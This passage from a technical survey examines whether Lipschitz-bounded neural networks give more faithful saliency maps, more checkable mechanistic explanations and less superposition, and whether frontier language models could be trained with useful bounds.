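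Edit distance fits text better. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. If one edit can change a classifier's vector of scores by at most K in Euclidean norm, and the top score exceeds the second-highest by M, then fewer than M/(√2·K) edits cannot change the predicted class.

Simple text classifiers can be given a sensitivity bound. Suppose a classifier converts every group of three neighbouring words into a vector of length at most 1 and adds up the vectors to get its scores. Replacing a word changes at most three groups, which removes up to three vectors from the sum and adds up to three new ones, so the scores change by at most 6. An insertion removes at most two groups and adds at most three, and a deletion does the reverse, so either changes the scores by at most 5. The bound, K, is therefore 6, and if the top score leads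 by 10, no single edit can change the answer. But two edits might, and the classifier can't relate words that are more than two places apart.

A transformer relates distant words, so one edit can affect its activations at every position. A spam filter should give the same answer despite a typing error, and an edit certificate could confirm that it does. But some tasks require the answer to change when a single word is replaced, as when "The shop is open" becomes "The shop is closed." A certificate that ruled out this change would also rule out the right answer.

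## Do bounded networks give clearer explanations of their outputs?

A certificate shows which changes would leave an answer the same, but not why the network gave that answer. For image classifiers, researchers usually try to explain the answer with a saliency map. In one large set of experiments, 1-Lipschitz networks had clearer saliency maps than ordinary networks. But the 1-Lipschitz networks also used an unusual training loss, and the experiments don't separate its effect from that of the bound.

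### Maps, counterfactuals and tests

The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the winning class's score with respect to the input, usually with each entry replaced by its absolute value. If the score is 3x₁ − 0.1x₂, the map is (3, 0.1), so a small change to x₁ affects the score 30 times as much as the same change to x₂. For a photograph, the map has one value per pixel and people view it as an image.

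In ordinary networks, a saliency map, which shows the gradient of the output with respect to each input pixel, often looks like noise. SmoothGrad reduces this noise by averaging the gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that would get a different answer, such as the same face with its mouth open instead of closed. An adversarial example also changes the answer, but its changes usually mean nothing to a person.

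Researchers judge maps in several ways:

- **Deletion and insertion.** Deletion replaces the most important pixels first, with black or random values, and records how fast the score falls. Insertion starts from a blank image and adds the most important pixels first.
- **Fidelity.** This test replaces random groups of pixels and correlates each group's total importance with the drop in the score.
- **Stability.** This test compares the maps of nearby inputs.
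- **Human agreement.** This test compares the map with the parts of the image that people consider important.

Only the first two test whether a map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network used. Both are imperfect, because a photograph with blacked-out patches is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone.

### A loss based on optimal transport

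Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, studied classifiers whose loss comes from optimal transport, the problem of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, the network has one score f(x), whose sign gives the class. The loss is

E₋[f(x)] − E₊[f(x)] + λ E[max(0, m − y f(x))],

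where E₊ and E₋ are averages over the two classes. The first two terms reward a large gap between the classes' average scores. The last term penalizes every example that isn't on the correct side by at least m, and λ sets its weight.

Without a Lipschitz bound, a network could lower the first two terms without limit by making its scores larger. A bound of 1 limits the gap between the average scores of the two classes. Suppose we pair each image x in the positive class with an image z in the negative class. Then f(x) − f(z) is at most ‖x − z‖ for every pair, so the gap is at most the average distance between partners. This holds for every pairing, so the gap can't exceed the smallest average distance that any pairing achieves. By a result from optimal transport theory, the best f reaches this limit exactly.

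To reach the limit, f must fall by ‖x − z‖ along the line from x to z, which has length ‖x − z‖. It can't fall at a rate greater than 1, so it must fall at exactly that rate the whole way. The gradient at x therefore has length 1, and moving against it leads straight to z. Serrurier and colleagues prove that this remains true when the loss includes the last term, although that term changes the transport problem.

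They also prove that if the classes don't overlap and m is small enough, the gradient points away from the nearest adversarial example. Moving against the gradient lowers the score at a rate of 1, so the score reaches zero at x − f(x)∇f(x). Because of the Lipschitz bound, no closer point can have a score of zero. For example, if the score is 2 and the gradient is (0.6, 0.8), subtracting (1.2, 1.6) from the input gives the nearest boundary point, at a distance of exactly 2.

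A Lipschitz bound alone does not guarantee clear explanations, since a constant function is also 1-Lipschitz. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a 1-Lipschitz network trained with a suitable loss and suitable examples approximates the signed distance to the boundary. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024) uses this approximation to represent geometric shapes.

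These theorems describe the function that exactly minimizes the loss, which a trained network only approximates. Optimal transport also pairs images by pixel distance rather than meaning, so the midpoint between two faces is a double exposure rather than a third face. To add a visible mustache to a portrait, Serrurier and colleagues moved it 5, 10 or 20 times the distance that should reach the boundary according to the theorem. Their pictures therefore show the effect of following the gradient rather than the smallest change that alters the answer.

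### What the experiments found

Serrurier and colleagues trained networks on Fashion MNIST, CelebA (portraits with labels such as "mustache"), photographs of cats and dogs, and ImageNet. Each bounded network had about as many layers and neurons as the ordinary network they compared it with. The table gives the results for plain gradient maps. Fidelity is the correlation when random values replace the pixels. Instability is one minus the rank correlation between the maps of nearby inputs, so a lower value is better.

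| Dataset | Fidelity: bounded | Fidelity: ordinary | Instability: bounded | Instability: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 0.156 | −0.001 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| CelebA, "mustache" | 0.244 | 0.052 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | 0.240 | 0.004 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The bounded networks did better in every row, though their fidelity was only slightly higher for cats and dogs. Their plain maps also had higher fidelity than any map of the ordinary networks, including those from more elaborate methods. But the fidelity is still low, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in how far the score falls.

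The deletion and insertion tests gave weaker results. Their scores aren't comparable between networks, so Serrurier and colleagues ranked six explanation methods within each network. With black replacement pixels, the plain gradient ranked higher in the bounded network on Fashion MNIST, fourth instead of fifth for deletion and fourth instead of sixth for insertion. On CelebA, it ranked second instead of first for deletion and last in both networks for insertion.

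Serrurier and colleagues also argue that bounded networks don't need SmoothGrad, because its averaging hardly changes their maps. This was true on CelebA, where the distance between plain and SmoothGrad maps was 0.0003 in the bounded network and 0.14 in the ordinary one. On ImageNet, the distance was about the same in both networks, and the bounded network's SmoothGrad maps had a fidelity of only 0.001, compared with 0.240 for its plain maps.

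In one test, the bounded networks' explanations matched people's judgments of what matters in an image better than the other networks' did. The test used ClickMe, a dataset that records which parts of about 200,000 ImageNet photographs people found important. A score of 1 means that an explanation map agrees with people as well as people agree with one another. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.33, and one trained specifically to match human attention scored 0.44. The bounded ResNet-50 scored 0.54, and a version with twice as many parameters scored 0.57, but both were less accurate than the ordinary network.

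### The bound, the loss or robustness?

The bounded and ordinary networks differed in more than the bound. The bounded ones used orthogonalized layers, GroupSort and the transport loss, while the ordinary ones used batch normalization (which rescales activations using averages over many examples), ReLU and cross-entropy. The only ablation compared the accuracy of networks trained with two versions of the transport loss, not the quality of their maps.

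Training the same bounded network with cross-entropy would show what the transport loss contributes. The reverse test, training an unbounded network with the transport loss, isn't possible because the loss has no minimum without a bound. There is some evidence that the bound helps without this loss. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that 1-Lipschitz networks gave more stable and consistent explanations than standard ones, and Serrurier and colleagues note that the original study didn't use networks trained with the transport loss. However, that study relied on measures its own researchers had proposed.

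A hard bound isn't necessary for clearer maps. In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues described an "unexpected benefit" of adversarial training, that structures in the photograph reappear in the network's gradients. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offered an explanation that starts with a linear classifier. If the score is x·z, the gradient is z and the distance from x to the boundary is

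|x·z| / ‖z‖.

This distance also measures how closely the gradient's direction matches the image, a property called alignment. For the image x = (3, 4), the gradient (1, 0) gives a distance of 3. The gradient (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction as x, gives 5, the largest possible distance. In this simple case, the most robust gradient looks like the image.

Etmann and colleagues tested the idea on networks trained with a penalty on the gradient of the loss, which discourages sensitivity but doesn't guarantee a bound on it. Stronger penalties made the networks more robust. Alignment rose with robustness on ImageNet and MNIST, though it levelled off on MNIST. They warn against equating alignment with interpretability. For example, the black background of an MNIST digit contributes nothing to x·z, even if the network relies on a stroke being absent there.

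Clear gradients don't seem to require much robustness either. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) found them in networks that gained little robustness because the attacks used in training were so small. The bounded ImageNet network may be a similar case. Serrurier and colleagues trained it with a loss margin of only 0.05, on pixel values they hadn't scaled to between 0 and 1. If those values spanned a range of 255, the commonly used certified radius of 36/255 would be 36 on this scale.

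Two comparisons with adversarial training gave different results. BlockMNIST attaches a meaningless block to each digit, so a good map of pixel importance should ignore half of the image. Among the 5% of pixels rated most important, 42.5% lay in the meaningless block for an ordinary network, but fewer than 1% did for either a bounded or an adversarially trained one. Among the top 30%, the share was 48.4% for the ordinary network, 32.9% for the bounded one and 29.9% for the adversarially trained one, so the bounded network had no advantage over adversarial training.

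On ClickMe, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 0.33, no better than the ordinary one. This suggests that the bound or the loss adds something beyond robustness. But the adversarially trained network was only 1.2 points less accurate than the ordinary one, so its adversarial training was probably mild, and stronger training might give a different result.

### Why robust networks have cleaner maps

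One proposed explanation is that photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) summarizes this argument, which Srinivas and colleagues made in 2023. If a network's output does not respond to changes that lead out of this region, its gradient can only point along the region, towards other realistic images. The 2026 study also found that more robust networks generally had more recognizable gradients, which help attackers reconstruct images that resemble the private training data.

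A network's gradient can be recognizable at one photograph even if its overall concept of the class differs from ours. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compared the main directions of variation in natural images with those in the inputs that networks assign to a class. The overlap was about chance level for standard networks and only slightly higher for the most robust ones.

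The maps look clean partly because of the type of attack used in training. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, studied why the maps of adversarially trained networks are sparse, with most pixels near zero. The usual attacks can change each pixel value by at most ε, so they can change a linear score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For a gradient with 3,072 entries and length 1, that sum is 1 if only one entry is non-zero and about 55 if all entries are equal in size. Training against such attacks therefore favours sparse gradients.

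Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer networks and a close variant of adversarial training. In experiments with larger networks, training against stronger attacks of this kind produced sparser maps, but training against Euclidean attacks didn't. Most bounded networks use the Euclidean norm, so this mechanism gives no reason to expect sparse maps from them.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that adversarial training made saliency maps sparser and more stable when they added noise to the input. But the maps became less stable relative to the model's scores. On CIFAR-10, the ratio of map change to score change rose from 2.33 to 2.55. Adversarial training also makes the scores less sensitive, which may explain part of the rise. Blurring an early layer's activations during training reduced the ratio on all three datasets, though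 only to 2.54 on CIFAR-10.

### Stable outputs with unstable gradients

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the output changes, but a gradient map shows the slope, which can still change abruptly. Consider

f(x) = sin(kx)/k.

The function f(x) = sin(kx)/k has slope cos(kx), which always lies between −1 and 1, so f is 1-Lipschitz for every positive k. The slope is 1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = π/k. With k = 1,000, these points are about 0.003 apart, and the output is zero at both and never exceeds 0.001 between them. Someone using the gradient to explain the output would conclude that raising x raises the score at x = 0 but lowers it at x = π/k.

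Stable gradients require a bound on curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. If the second derivative is at most C in size, the slope changes by at most C times the distance moved, so it can go from 1 to −1 only over a distance of at least 2/C. The second derivative of sin(kx)/k reaches k in size, so no single C bounds it for every k.

The transport loss discourages this rapidly wiggling function because the wiggles give almost no gap between the classes' average scores, while a steady slope of 1 gives the largest gap. This is a reason to think that the bound and the loss together improve gradients more than the bound alone, although the theorem still doesn't limit curvature.

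In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to photographs so that each explanation map from an ordinary network would match the map for an unrelated image. They tested six explanation methods, with 100 images each. Every image kept its predicted class, and the output typically changed by about 0.001. In one example, the new map displayed the words "this explanation was manipulated". Serrurier and colleagues tested stability only with random changes, so their results don't show whether bounded networks resist such an attack.

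Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, between two inputs with the same output, the gradient's direction changes by at most the largest curvature times the length of the path between them along the surface of equal output. ReLU has a kink at zero, where its curvature is infinite. They therefore replace it with softplus,

(1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx)),

a rounded version of ReLU whose greatest curvature is β/4. A smaller β gives a lower limit on how much the map can change. They use softplus only to compute the explanation, which makes manipulation much harder, but the map then describes a smoothed version of the network and not the one that made the decision.

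Building the smoothness into the network avoids this mismatch. For a single unit with weights w, Bhusal and colleagues show that the gradient changes by at most the activation's maximum curvature times ‖w‖² per unit of distance the input moves. With ‖w‖ = 1 and softplus at β = 10, that is 2.5, so over a distance of 36/255 the gradient changes by at most about 0.35. Small weights therefore keep the gradient stable if the activation is smooth, but GroupSort has kinks like ReLU, so this bound doesn't cover it. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) limits curvature directly, and *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) trains networks to give consistent maps under attack.

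An unstable explanation can still be correct. Suppose a class occupies the interval from −1 to 1 and the score is the distance to the nearer end, 1 − |x|. At x = 0.01 the shortest way out is to the right, and at x = −0.01 it is to the left. The gradient changes sign between these points and is correct at both. Smoothing out the change would make the explanation more stable but less faithful.

A Lipschitz bound is enough to limit how much an explanation can change if the explanation compares outputs instead of slopes. SHAP scores each input feature by the average change in the output when that feature is added to various sets of the others. If the whole input moves by δ, each output moves by at most L‖δ‖, so each difference between two outputs moves by at most 2L‖δ‖. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) derives a limit of 2√d·L‖δ‖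 on the change in all d SHAP values together, measured by Euclidean distance. For a small colour image and L = 1, this limit is loose, at about 111 times the change in the input.

### What a clean map can leave out

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, so it can miss an input that would matter only if another input were removed. The function max(x₁, x₂) is 1-Lipschitz, and GroupSort computes it exactly. At (1, 0.9), its gradient is (1, 0), which attributes the output entirely to the first input. But setting the first input to zero lowers the output only from 1 to 0.9, because the second input then becomes the maximum.

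A map can also highlight an input that never varies. Suppose the second input is zero in all real data, and the score is 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Only x₁ affects the score on real data, but x₂'s value in the map is nine times as large. This function satisfies a Lipschitz bound of 1, since its gradient has length of about 0.91. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that one can freely choose a model's slopes in directions that real data never take, so a dishonest developer could train a model to display a misleading map without changing its answers. A Lipschitz bound limits only how steep these slopes can be.

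Whether an explanation matches human judgment is a separate question from whether it is faithful to the network. If a network recognizes ships by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water. That map would score badly if people had marked the ship, while an unfaithful map that highlights the ship would score well. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that claims about robust networks matching human perception rest mostly on visualizations.

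Attractive maps can also increase trust in a less accurate model. Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students to rate maps from 1 to 5. Average trust in the classification was 2.02 for ordinary networks and 3.08 for adversarially trained ones, although adversarial training had lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.9% to 80.5%. Some students called the sharper maps incomplete.

Even a faithful map shows only where the network is sensitive, not what it detects there or which internal features it uses. A bright patch over a cat's eyes could mean that the network responds to their colour or to their shape. A counterfactual can be more specific. Serrurier and colleagues concluded from their altered images that one network tells cats from dogs mainly by eye colour and nose size, but they didn't check this by changing only those features.

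### From photographs to text

All of these experiments used image classifiers, and Bhusal and colleagues list transformers as untested, so the evidence for clearer maps is hard to extend to language models. But the mathematical examples apply to any network, so a bound on a language model wouldn't make its gradients stable either.

The transport theorem depends on moving smoothly from one input to another. One can change a pixel slightly, but there is no word partway between "open" and "closed". If all word embeddings are at least 1.41 apart, any step of less than 0.7 from the embedding of "open" ends at a point whose nearest word is still "open". The gradient may therefore describe the model's sensitivity correctly without leading to a different text.

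The loss would also need to change for language models. It compares a small number of classes, and Serrurier and colleagues found the counterfactuals unconvincing on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and a person may want an explanation of a whole paragraph.

SHAP suits text better because it can leave out whole words. But its stability guarantee still depends on the network's Lipschitz bound, and the bounded language model that matched its baseline's accuracy had a bound far too large to be useful.

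## Does a bound make a network's internal mechanisms easier to find?

A useful Lipschitz bound would help people check an explanation of a network's internal mechanism, because it would limit the effect of small mistakes in the explanation, but there is much less reason to think it would help them find the explanation. The direct test would be to train matching networks with and without a bound and look for the same circuit (the small set of internal parts that carries out one task) in both. No such study appears to have been published, so the evidence is indirect and comes from research on proofs, superposition and sparse networks.

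### How far an error in an explanation can travel

Suppose a researcher replaces one part of a network, g, with a simpler stand-in, ĝ, that errs by at most e. If the later layers, h, have a Lipschitz bound L, then

‖h(ĝ(x)) − h(g(x))‖ ≤ L ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ Le.

With e = 0.01 and L = 1, the output scores move by at most 0.01. If the top score leads by 0.7, the prediction can't change, because the lead shrinks by at most √2 × 0.01, or about 0.014. Any L below about 49 would also guarantee the same prediction.

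With L = 10⁵⁰, the limit on the output error is 10⁴⁸, which is too large to be useful. To guarantee that a score leading by 0.7 stays highest, the stand-in would have to be accurate to about 5 × 10⁻⁵¹, far finer than the precision of the network's own arithmetic. Rescaling the scores wouldn't help, because it would shrink the lead by the same factor as the bound.

Researchers can also check a stand-in without a bound, by running the network with it and comparing the outputs with the original network's on a sample of inputs. A bound helps only on untested inputs, and only if the researcher can prove that the stand-in's own error stays below e on those inputs too. It doesn't help researchers choose ĝ, which is usually the hard part.

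### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross and colleagues trained tiny transformers to find the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. These models show in detail how leftover errors can spoil a proof. Each model has a single attention head, which gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to.

The longest proof runs a model on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. A second proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues show that if a model is right on all the related inputs of this kind, it is also right on an input with four different numbers. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power. Their other 100 proof strategies are shorter still and depend on the explanation of the attention head.

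The head takes its scores from a 64-by-64 table, the product of four matrices. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the table's largest singular value is about 7,440 and the second largest is below 15. The dominant direction corresponds to the rule "attend to larger numbers". Increasing a number by one adds about 7 to its score, before the usual division by √32.

A short proof keeps the dominant directions of the four matrices and must bound the rest. Multiplying the four leftover matrices together shows that they change the difference between two scores by less than 1.85, or about a quarter of a step, but the shortest proofs are designed to avoid that multiplication. The table shows the results of using matrix norms instead.

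| How the proof limits the leftovers | Largest possible error | Error in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and check every entry | 1.85 | 0.26 |
| Multiply the matrices, then take the spectral norm | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the four spectral norms | 43 | 6 |
| Multiply the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 390 |

The third row uses the composition rule for Lipschitz bounds. It overstates the error by a factor of about 23 because the leftover matrices don't stretch the same directions. With a possible error of six steps, a proof can't rule out that the model attends to 50 as much as to 56. The bound in the last row is useless because the numbers are at most 63 steps apart.

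Gross and colleagues also devised a limit based on differences within each row, which reduced the possible error to 5.7 without multiplying all four matrices. Averaged over 151 models, proofs that used the row differences for this step guaranteed an accuracy of 67.5%, compared with 28% for proofs of similar length that used singular values alone.

The quality of the explanation also mattered. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be tighter in models where the dominant direction accounted for more of the table. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity, and lists later work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

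Gross and colleagues speculate that many networks have no short, understandable account of why small errors don't compound from layer to layer. A useful bound would provide one, because it would guarantee that the later layers can't magnify the errors. This is probably the best argument for bounded networks in mechanistic interpretability, though it concerns checking an explanation that someone already has.

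The same constraint would also change the mechanism, though. If each of the four matrices had a spectral norm of at most 1, any two scores for the same query could differ by at most √2, or 0.25 after the division by √32. The most favoured number would then get at most 1.28 times as much attention as the least favoured one, so the head would produce something close to an average instead of the maximum. A bounded network would have to find the largest number in another way, for example by sorting, which might be easier to understand.

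### Replacement models for language models

Such proofs are far out of reach for large language models, so researchers trace circuits through approximate copies of the models. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a long list of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one recognizable feature. The sum never matches the original vector exactly, and later layers process the difference too.

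Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used a related method to graph how features influence one another in production language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out that the method doesn't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. They also note that the connections between features are noisy when computed for the whole model, so researchers get clean circuits only for one prompt at a time. They add that a circuit built from learned features may reflect the researchers' choice of features as well as the model's own mechanism.

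Farid's measurements on Pythia suggest that a leftover error of 0.01 at the bottom of the trained six-layer model could grow to about 10 at the top. A proof that multiplied the layers' individual stretch factors would have to allow for an error of 2 million. An error that doesn't point in the worst direction would grow less.

These figures come from eight short prompts and apply only to small errors. If they are typical, a bound would help someone who needs a proof more than someone who traces circuits on ordinary text, where errors mostly don't compound even without a bound. It also wouldn't help with the unexplained attention patterns, which are a gap in the explanation rather than a growing error.

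### A stable network can still be unreadable

A network's mechanism might still be hard to find even with a bound small enough to contain every error. The arguments in this part are based on examples, not experimental results about interpretability.

A bounded function can contain an arbitrary table, as the extension theorem shows. The 1-Lipschitz network that memorized random labels for the CIFAR-100 training photographs did so. With 50,000 photographs and 100 possible labels, the random labels take about 330,000 bits to write down, and no explanation of the network that reproduces them all could be much shorter. A bound therefore doesn't by itself make a short explanation possible. Networks trained on real labels may still be easier to explain, because those labels have regularities to learn.

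Orthogonal layers can also hide features that would otherwise be easy to see. Suppose one neuron responds to French text and another to questions. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two neurons that each respond to both. If the next layer rotates them back, the network computes the same function. With 1,024 neurons, an orthogonal matrix whose entries are all 1/32 or −1/32 spreads every feature evenly over all of them. The identity matrix leaves each feature on its own neuron. Both matrices have singular values all equal to one, so no constraint on stretching can favour the readable arrangement over the scrambled one.

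This works only where the network is linear between the two rotations. If a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, rotating its inputs changes what it computes, which can favor features that line up with neurons. But LipNeXt, the largest bounded image classifier, mixes its channels with learned orthogonal matrices in every block, so its channels needn't correspond to anything recognizable.

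In the other direction, a chaotic system can have a mechanism that everyone understands. The logistic map,

x → 4x(1 − x),

has the same Lyapunov exponent as the doubling rule described earlier, ln 2. A difference of 10⁻¹² between two starting points grows to about the size of the whole interval from 0 to 1 in roughly 40 steps. Nobody can forecast the fiftieth value from a starting point known to twelve decimal places, yet the rule fits on one line and completely explains each step. What chaos defeats is an approximate explanation, as the second premise of the argument for analyzability claims. Removing the chaos makes an approximation safer to use, but someone still has to discover what it should be.

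### Superposition and adversarial fragility

The one known way robustness might make a network's parts easier to separate is by affecting superposition, which many researchers blame for making individual neurons hard to read. A layer with 20 neurons has only 20 perpendicular directions. If most features are absent most of the time, the layer can store many more than 20 features along overlapping directions, though they interfere somewhat when several are active together.

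Elhage and colleagues linked superposition to adversarial examples in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained small networks to compress a list of features and then recover it. The networks' vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features stored per dimension. They were reluctant to say how much superposition explains adversarial examples in real networks, because other good theories don't involve it.

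Such a toy model compresses the features x to Wx and recovers them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Suppose 100 features, each stored as a direction of length one, share 20 dimensions as evenly as possible. All the singular values of W are then √5, or about 2.24, and no other arrangement gives a smaller spectral norm. An attacker who spreads a perturbation of length 1 over the interfering features can shift the input to one ReLU by about 2.24, compared with at most 1 if the feature had a dimension to itself.

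The same calculation suggests that a Lipschitz bound limiting the spectral norm of W to 1 would shrink the stored features to about 0.45 of their former length. Because the network reads them out with the same weights, it would recover each one at only a fifth of its strength. The directions would overlap as much as before, so a 1-Lipschitz network can still have superposition. But its margins would be smaller, so training for large margins under a bound should discourage superposition. This too is only an argument, and nobody seems to have measured superposition in a network trained that way.

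The experiments so far have used adversarial training instead of a bound. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained 30 toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, varying how often the features appeared from always to 10% of the time. As the features became rarer, the models packed more of them into each dimension and became more vulnerable to adversarial examples, apart from a dip where the features settled into pairs of opposite directions.

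Gorton and Lewis then trained the models on an equal mixture of clean and attacked examples. This made the models more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair they examined in detail, the non-robust model had about twice as much interference between features. Many of the robust models were more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters too.

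Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so nobody can count how many share a dimension. As an indirect measure, Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations of ResNet18 classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reproduced the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, as one would expect if those networks had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis couldn't think of another explanation, but one candidate is that the activations of robust networks vary in fewer ways, because these networks can't rely on faint patterns in the data. That would also make the activations easier to reproduce.

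Attacked images also activated more of the autoencoders' features, as the interference account predicts. In the network's last stage, a clean image activated 126 features on average. A strong attack with many small steps raised this to 351, but a weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128.

A second study, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), used toy models and vision transformers to show that the arrangement of overlapping features predicts which classes are easiest to attack and whether an attack on one network works on another. It concludes that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability but doesn't establish that superposition is necessary. If other causes matter as much, a bound could make a network robust while leaving most of its superposition in place.

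Gorton and Lewis note a drawback if superposition turns out to be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. Superposition lets a small network imitate a much larger one, so a network that gives it up to become robust has to store fewer features. That might partly explain why robust classifiers are less accurate. It would also mean that robustness and readability require the same sacrifice, so a developer who had already given up features for one might get some of the other without giving up more.

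### Limiting connections instead of stretch

Researchers who want separable parts can train for them directly. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. After every update, they kept the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models.

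Sparsity and a Lipschitz bound are independent constraints. The matrix diag(1000, 1000) is as sparse as an invertible matrix can be, but it magnifies every difference a thousandfold. An orthogonal matrix whose entries are all 1/32 or −1/32 does not magnify any difference, but it has no zeros. A matrix that only reorders its inputs satisfies both constraints, so a network could in principle combine them.

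To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks about Python code, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performs well when every neuron outside it is fixed at its average activation. At the same language-modelling loss, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ones. Disabling only the circuit greatly reduced performance on the task, which is evidence that the model uses it.

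One of these circuits determines whether a quotation closes with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes (neurons or similar units) and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text. The circuit's four main components have only 41 connections in total, including those to the rest of the network, so a person might have found this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

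Another circuit determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and uses a high average to detect nested lists. Understanding this mechanism let Gao and colleagues correctly predict that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The circuit was therefore easy to fool even though it was readable. The same trick also fooled ordinary models of similar ability.

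Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. Making them wider with the same number of non-zero weights improved both their ability and their readability, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Newhouse and colleagues' bounded transformer matched its baseline with much less additional computation, but its bound was too large to limit errors usefully, whereas Gao and colleagues measured a gain in readability.

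Later studies confirm part of that gain. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, and they tested the rule on new text. In the closest comparison, between a sparse and an ordinary model with the same architecture, 9.6% of the sparse model's non-zero weights passed, compared with 1.5% of the ordinary model's. The share was 15% in one of Gao and colleagues' models. By this strict test, most of the weights left after sparse training still have no short description.

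Small circuits can also miss part of the mechanism. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracted circuits of 20 neurons for 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. For 14 prompts, the circuit alone gave the expected word at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave it. But removing the circuit cut the word's probability to a fifth or less for only 11 prompts. For the other prompts, the rest of the model could still produce the word. Pruning a trained network to make its weights sparse also doesn't guarantee simple computation. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular but not its computation.

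A constraint can also replace the mechanism that researchers wanted to understand. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes a trained model's attention sparse through further training. On two standard tasks in GPT-2, only about 40 to 50% of the most important attention heads were the same before and after. The paper describes this as expected, because the method is meant to reorganize the computation into simpler pathways. But a circuit found in the sparse version may therefore not exist in the original.

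Gao and colleagues are trying to close this gap by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations at every layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the text with the other type. Anyone who found a clear mechanism in a bounded copy of a language model would need a similar test before concluding that the original uses the same mechanism.

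## Could a frontier model be trained with a useful bound?

Developers of large language models already limit the size of many weights and activations to keep training stable, but these limits are too loose, or cover too little of the model, to bound its sensitivity usefully. A useful bound at that scale isn't ruled out, though it would probably require a different architecture.

Companies rarely publish how they train frontier models, the most capable models of their time, so most of the evidence comes from models with public weights. One of the largest is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters. Its developers estimate in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trails the leading closed models by three to six months in reasoning.

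### The limit from weight decay

DeepSeek trains most of its weight matrices with Muon. As an earlier section showed, weight decay of strength λ then keeps a matrix's spectral norm at or below 1/λ, provided that the updates have a norm of at most 1 before the learning rate scales them. For λ = 0.1, the bound is 10.

*Training Deep Learning Models with Norm-Constrained LMOs* (Pethick, Xie et al., 2025) derives this limit by treating the new weights as a weighted average of the old weights and a matrix with a norm of at most 1/λ. The average's norm can't exceed the larger of the two matrices' norms. *LionMuon* (2026) describes this result as minimizing the loss over weights inside a ball of radius 1/λ.

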